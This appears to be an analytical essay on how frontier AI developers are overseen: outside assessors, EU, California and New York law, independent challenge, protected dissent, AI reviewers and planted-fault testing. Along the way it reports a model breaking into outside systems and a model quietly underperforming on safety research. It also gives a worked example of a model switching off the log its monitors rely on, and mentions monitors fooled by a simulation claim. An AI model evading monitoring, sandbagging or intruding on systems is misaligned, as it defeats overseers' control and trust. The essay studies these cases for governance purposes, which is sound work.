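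A gradual start makes sense when outsiders will handle some of the industry's most valuable secrets, but Altman did not promise a gradual start, which makes it harder to accept. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he notes that the company linked it to commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

The best measure of the pilot may be how many requests for more access OpenAI grants. If Transluce reports in January that it received nearly everything it asked for, the restrictions will look like ordinary caution, but if it received little, they will look like a way to control the findings.

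Anthropic made its pledge first, but the clearest public result so far seems to be METR's investigation of the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. METR's terms for talking to employees seem more generous than Apollo's at OpenAI, but the investigation is temporary and starts from particular incidents. A permanent evaluator with an employee's access, who could visit teams that had reported no problem, would be a bigger step.

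### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union requires more of developers than any other jurisdiction. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

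Under the code, a company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the process works. The executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. Gomez and colleagues explain that the assurance results must reach the board or an equivalent body, but the company can choose whether internal auditors or someone else does the assurance work. OpenAI assigns oversight "for EU purposes" to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who may not be able to stop a training run in California.

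Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe, and companies that searched early but found nobody suitable. For each model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that explanation fail, which is close to asking for defeaters. The code also calls for a healthy risk culture and suggests checking whether staff feel able to challenge decisions.

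The code requires companies to use judgment, but the regulator receives that judgment as documents. Officials will be doing outcome-focused review if they ask whether the reasons are convincing, but if they check only that each section is present, companies will soon learn to write the sections without careful judgment behind them.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and describe its internal governance, but the law doesn't require a risk officer, an internal auditor or a board committee. The developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators and, with each new model, report how far they were involved, though it could lawfully report that they weren't involved at all. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are valuable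 because outsiders rarely see that use.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The penalty encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise little, since a promise such as "may consider a pause" is very hard to violate. But the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't publish reassurances that its own staff know to be wrong.

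New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers, and any court that had to rule on the question, would have had to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. After negotiations with the governor, New York dropped this ban and adopted requirements much like California's. The act will require developers to publish a framework, disclose outside evaluation, and report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours. It also sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department supervises banks, so it has some experience judging whether a company with good documentation is also well run.

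None of the three gives embedded assessors a right to enter a company or stay there. OpenAI wants Congress to require independent assessments, and in September it endorsed two bills that California's legislature had passed. Lehane writes that one would have the state designate qualified assessors and the other would set independence rules for AI auditors. For now, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work at OpenAI because it invited them.

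## What would these designs need in order to work at a frontier AI developer?

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in October 2026 in an essay in The Atlantic. He argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to an AFP report in Newtalk (2026). He blamed recent errors on how quickly and flexibly people worked.

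Nuclear plants can be careful partly because a reactor runs for decades on much the same design, a regulator can shut it down, and no rival wins the plant's customers by starting up a month sooner. AI developers would have to use the five designs in much less favorable conditions.

### Experts who are free to disagree

A reviewer has to understand a model well enough to find its faults, and can't work for the people who want to release it. Few people meet both conditions, because most people who know the strongest models well learned about them at the companies that build them.

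Reporting lines make the shortage worse. In 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Working alongside researchers can help safety staff hear about problems early and get the training changed, but an executive who wants to hold back a model then reports to someone whose job is to produce models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for the main dangers all report to the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

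Experts also leave. Aidatumpoint counted the head of safety systems who left in July as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years. Such departures are in effect unplanned rotation, which brings in newcomers but gives them no time to learn from the veterans.

A developer that trains several models at once could have people from one project review another, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory does with engineers who don't work on the mission under review. These reviewers would have the skills and would need little new access to secrets, but they would still own shares in the same company as the people they review.

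### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, announced the fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, in November. Google had already released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026), one of them only three weeks after the previous one (Axios, *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*, 2026). At that pace, resolving a single dissent could take longer than the gap between two models, even on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new, faster timetable. At OpenAI too, "release cycles have come down greatly", according to a memo by its chief research officer quoted by aidatumpoint.

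Counting releases exaggerates the problem, because several versions of a model may share most of their training and evidence. Reviewers can then keep the parts of the safety case that still apply and concentrate on what changed. Someone outside the team that wants to release the model should decide whether a change is small enough for this. Reviewers can also start during training, as OpenAI's guidelines require, rather than in the final weeks.

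Companies do sometimes delay releases. Google had promised its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and still hadn't released it in early September, when Meta's chief AI officer mocked the company by writing "gemini who?" Constantin reports that, around the time Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra because the model had failed the company's safety tests. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but a failed test is easier to act on than a reviewer's unproven suspicion.

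### Finding out who was right

Someone who approves an AI model may not learn whether they judged its risks correctly, because the company may replace the model within months, before a rare fault has had time to appear. A loan officer, by contrast, learns within a few years which borrowers defaulted.

Feedback on common faults comes much faster. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, when a limited group of employees tried it, failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This works well when the first failure is small. Robinson objects that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that more capable models make this approach too dangerous.

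Reviewers can get more feedback by checking their forecasts against results, as banks do with trading losses. Before each release, they could estimate the chance that monitors will catch an escape attempt in the first month, or that users will find a way around a safeguard. If a reviewer gives 50 such events a 10 percent chance each, about five should happen. If 15 happen, she is underestimating the risk. Like the banks' test, this covers only fairly common events, but a reviewer who does badly on those probably shouldn't be trusted to judge the risk of catastrophes.

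Later reviewers also need the original evidence. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal use, according to 卜. A reviewer could use these records to reconsider an old decision without knowing how it turned out.

### Who could refuse from outside

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model, although the European Commission can restrict or recall one under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. This would add expertise and independence, but those institutions could not veto a release unless legislators also gave them that power.

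For now, the closest substitutes are bodies inside the companies. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. He said it had asked for information or more data on many other occasions, according to Not For Private Gain.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, on paper, the Trust can delay or stop a release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, doubts that this will matter much because the trustees don't make day-to-day decisions. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the seven founders can also dissolve the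 Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could therefore ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Dissolving the Trust would be fairly hard, since any one founder could prevent it by refusing.

### What a delay costs the people who decide on it

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately. According to NPR, its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, though individual holdings surely vary a lot. If news of a delayed model cut the share price by 5 percent, the average employee would lose about $2 million on paper, and a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $1 billion.

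The listing also makes a delay easier to afford, because a company that has just raised over $100 billion won't run out of cash while it repeats some tests. Chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as safety requires and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." But the company's culture may be harder to protect than its budget. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Fortune it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The company says it remains true to its original vision.

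A developer could pay its reviewers entirely in cash, at rates that match what their colleagues earn in shares. This would be expensive, but it follows the banks' principle that a risk officer shouldn't profit from the trades she approves. It would do nothing about competition between developers, which Altman, whose company has postponed its own listing, calls a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and a bad thing. A developer loses less by delaying if its rivals delay too, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing the frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues.

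### AI models as reviewers

AI models could ease the shortage of experts and time. Anthropic's second search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all. A model can also check every citation in a safety case overnight, and it owns no shares in the developer that could bias its review.

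But a reviewer model may have the same faults as the model it reviews, especially if one company trained both with similar data and rewards. If training rewarded both models for confident explanations, the reviewer may accept a confident excuse. Some of Anthropic's new monitors would have made a similar mistake, because they accepted a model's claim that it was in a simulation. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same provider tended to share more errors, but so did the most accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

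A second reviewer is much less useful if it misses the same faults as the first, just as a safety case is weaker when its arguments share an assumption. If a company's training leaves both models unable to detect the same 15 percent of faults, the pair will miss at least that many, and adding more copies will hardly help.

A capable model may also do safety work poorly. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it (Mowshowitz, *AI #194*, 2026).

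A model from another company would share fewer faults, but the developer would have to show its secrets to a rival's system. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, though that model might be less capable. Whichever it chooses, it is probably safest for now to let AI reviewers raise objections but not approve anything. People should also check a random sample of what the models didn't object to, because a missed fault produces no objection for anyone to read. Effective challenge also requires influence, which a model can't supply, so someone with authority still has to act on what it finds.

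### One release in 14 days

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding model in 14 days, and a rival has just released a good one. The developer's model has a fault that nobody has recognized. On tasks lasting more than a few hours, it sometimes switches off a log that slows it down, and the company's monitors depend on that log.

First, suppose the company uses only a checklist. A release manager works through 40 items. Testers run the required safety tests, all on tasks of under an hour, and the model passes. On day 5 an engineer notices that a log stopped during an overnight job and mentions it in a chat channel, where someone guesses that it's a software bug. On day 13 the manager shows the executive in charge 40 completed items, and the next day the company releases the model. The executive saw no reason to stop the release, and the engineer who had noticed the problem with the log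 had no power to. Everyone followed every step, and the work took about 30 person-days.

With the five designs, the same two weeks might go like this:

| Days | Step | What people learn | Who can stop the release | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Safety case: the team argues that the model leaves its monitoring alone | The evidence comes only from tasks of under an hour | The executive in charge | 20 person-days |
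| 2–6 | Independent challenge by a veteran and, through rotation, a newcomer | The newcomer asks how long customers' tasks run, and some run for two days | Either reviewer, unless the chief executive overrules them in writing | 22 person-days |
| 5–7 | Protected dissent: the engineer files a report and gets an answer within two days | A log stopped during a long job | The head of safety, who has to answer | 3 person-days |
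| 7–11 | The team tests the doubt on 400 long tasks | The company counts 6 cases in which the model switched off the log | The reviewers and the head of safety | 10 person-days and $300,000 of computing |
| 10–12 | Supervisory review: officials grade 40 of the transcripts before seeing the company's grades | They find a case that the company had graded as harmless, so there may be about 10 more among the 400 | The outside authority | 10 person-days |

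On day 13 the reviewers want to hold the release and the head of product wants to go ahead. They agree to move the log to a computer the model can't reach and to limit customers to tasks under an hour. The officials accept this, and the company releases the limited version on day 14. It removes the limit three weeks later, after more training and another round of long tests.

The added work comes to 65 person-days, which costs $260,000 at $4,000 a day. Computing brings the total to $560,000. If long tasks would have earned $1 million a day, the three-week limit costs another $21 million, about 37 times as much as the review. These numbers are invented, but the proportion could easily be similar at a large developer. Reviewing a model costs much less than acting on what the reviewers find, so a company could pay for all five designs and still face strong pressure to ignore them on day 13.

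The example is an easy test of the designs because one good question exposes the fault and a simple limit contains it. The team could write its safety case in three days only if it had collected the evidence during training. The outside authority in the example does not exist. An embedded assessor might find the extra case but could not stop the release.

### How review becomes routine

Safety cases had turned into paperwork by the time the Nimrod crashed, and the other designs can too. *Independent challenge* becomes routine when reviewers learn which objections the company will tolerate and raise only those. To check for this, the team can write down its plan before the review starts, and someone can later record what changed. OpenAI's two requested delays would be impressive out of 10 reviews but not out of 100.

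Releases alone are too few to show whether review changes decisions. If review changes 10 percent of decisions, there is a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) that 12 launches in a row go ahead unchanged. A developer should also count smaller decisions, such as whether an alert was real or a test result met a threshold. It shouldn't set a target for how many decisions change, because a team could add an absurd proposal for reviewers to remove.

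A *safety case* becomes routine when the team copies the last one and changes the model's name. A reviewer can compare the two documents and look for passages that stayed the same although the facts had changed. She can also ask the person responsible for a claim to defend it without notes.

*Supervisory review* can become predictable. If officials always ask for the same kinds of transcripts, the company will take most care over those, so officials should reserve some of their time for whatever makes them curious. With *rotation*, a newcomer may simply adopt the judgments in her predecessor's file. If her first three months of reports closely match the veteran's last three, someone should find out whether she examined the evidence herself.

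*Protected dissent* needs the closest watch, because a company can reply to every objection on time without addressing any of them. An expert who knows neither the dissenter nor the person replying could judge whether each reply deals with the argument. The company should also compare dissenters' pay and promotions over the next two years with those of similar colleagues. At OpenAI, where a team member writes a dissent report on each safety case, a reader could check whether the same few objections keep coming back and how often they change a training run. Korbak and colleagues wrote that after their dismissal "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." An anonymous quiz on what employees may tell an outside assessor would show whether that's true.

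### Planted faults

None of these checks can show how many faults the reviewers missed. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested a way to estimate this for software. Someone plants known faults in a program, and the share of them that testers find is an estimate of the share of real faults they have found.

Suppose an AI developer plants 20 faults in the material its reviewers receive, such as a miscopied test result, a monitor that skips one type of file, and a claim whose evidence comes from an older model. The reviewers find 14 of the 20, or 70 percent, along with 7 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 70 percent of those too. That puts the total at about 10 real faults (7 ÷ 0.7), with about 3 still to be found.

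The estimate is rough. Finding 14 of 20 planted faults is consistent with a true detection rate of about 46 to 88 percent, which implies between 8 and 15 real faults. A bigger worry is that planted faults are usually easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them. If reviewers find real faults only half as often as planted ones, there are about 20 real faults instead of 10, and 13 are still hidden. Old faults that earlier reviewers missed are better to plant than invented ones.

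Developers can plant faults in models too. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find the fault. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, without access to its inner workings or training data, and did not find the objective. A single exercise with four teams is limited evidence, but it supports the assessors' view that they need access to more than the finished product.

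Planted faults take up reviewers' time and can annoy them. Someone outside the review team also has to keep a sealed list of the faults and make sure every one is removed before the company relies on the document. Still, planting faults is the only test here that measures whether reviewers notice problems, and it works equally well on people and AI models.

### Doubts that end up in court

Safety cases, dissents and lists of defeaters all involve writing down what could go wrong. After a disaster, the victims' lawyers will ask for these documents. An email that says "I don't think the monitors would catch this" could cost a company billions, so its lawyers may reasonably advise engineers to raise their doubts by phone. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if internal doubts contradict what the company told investors. Developers already have reason to fear lawsuits, since NPR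 reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies often send sensitive questions through their lawyers because courts generally protect legal advice from disclosure. Fewer engineers then see the doubts raised in those questions, which defeats much of the purpose of writing them down.

Aviation has tried a more direct remedy. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. This lets the board give its opinion on what caused a crash without deciding who pays. Airline employees' reports have weaker protection. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida shielded pilots' voluntary safety reports from the victims' lawyers. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused to do the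 same, so employees can't know in advance whether a court will protect their reports.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organization, and lawyers generally can't obtain that analysis. Medical records stay available, so a patient can still prove what happened. Hospitals and patients have fought over which documents the act protects, and in 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that it did not protect incident reports that state law already required.

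The University of Michigan's hospitals took the opposite approach and started telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims may have been falling across the state anyway, so we can't credit the program with the whole drop, but openness evidently did not cause a surge in lawsuits.

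A law for AI developers could keep dissent reports and lists of defeaters out of civil lawsuits, but not test results, transcripts or alerts. Regulators could still read everything. A serious objection is that people harmed by a model may need the protected documents to prove that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. Legislators could partly address this by protecting a written doubt only if the company answered it, with reasons, within a fixed time.

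Even without a new law, a developer that recorded a doubt, tested it and explained its decision can use that record to show a court that it took care, which is hard to do from memory. OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, which the public knows about because Kolter described them in court.
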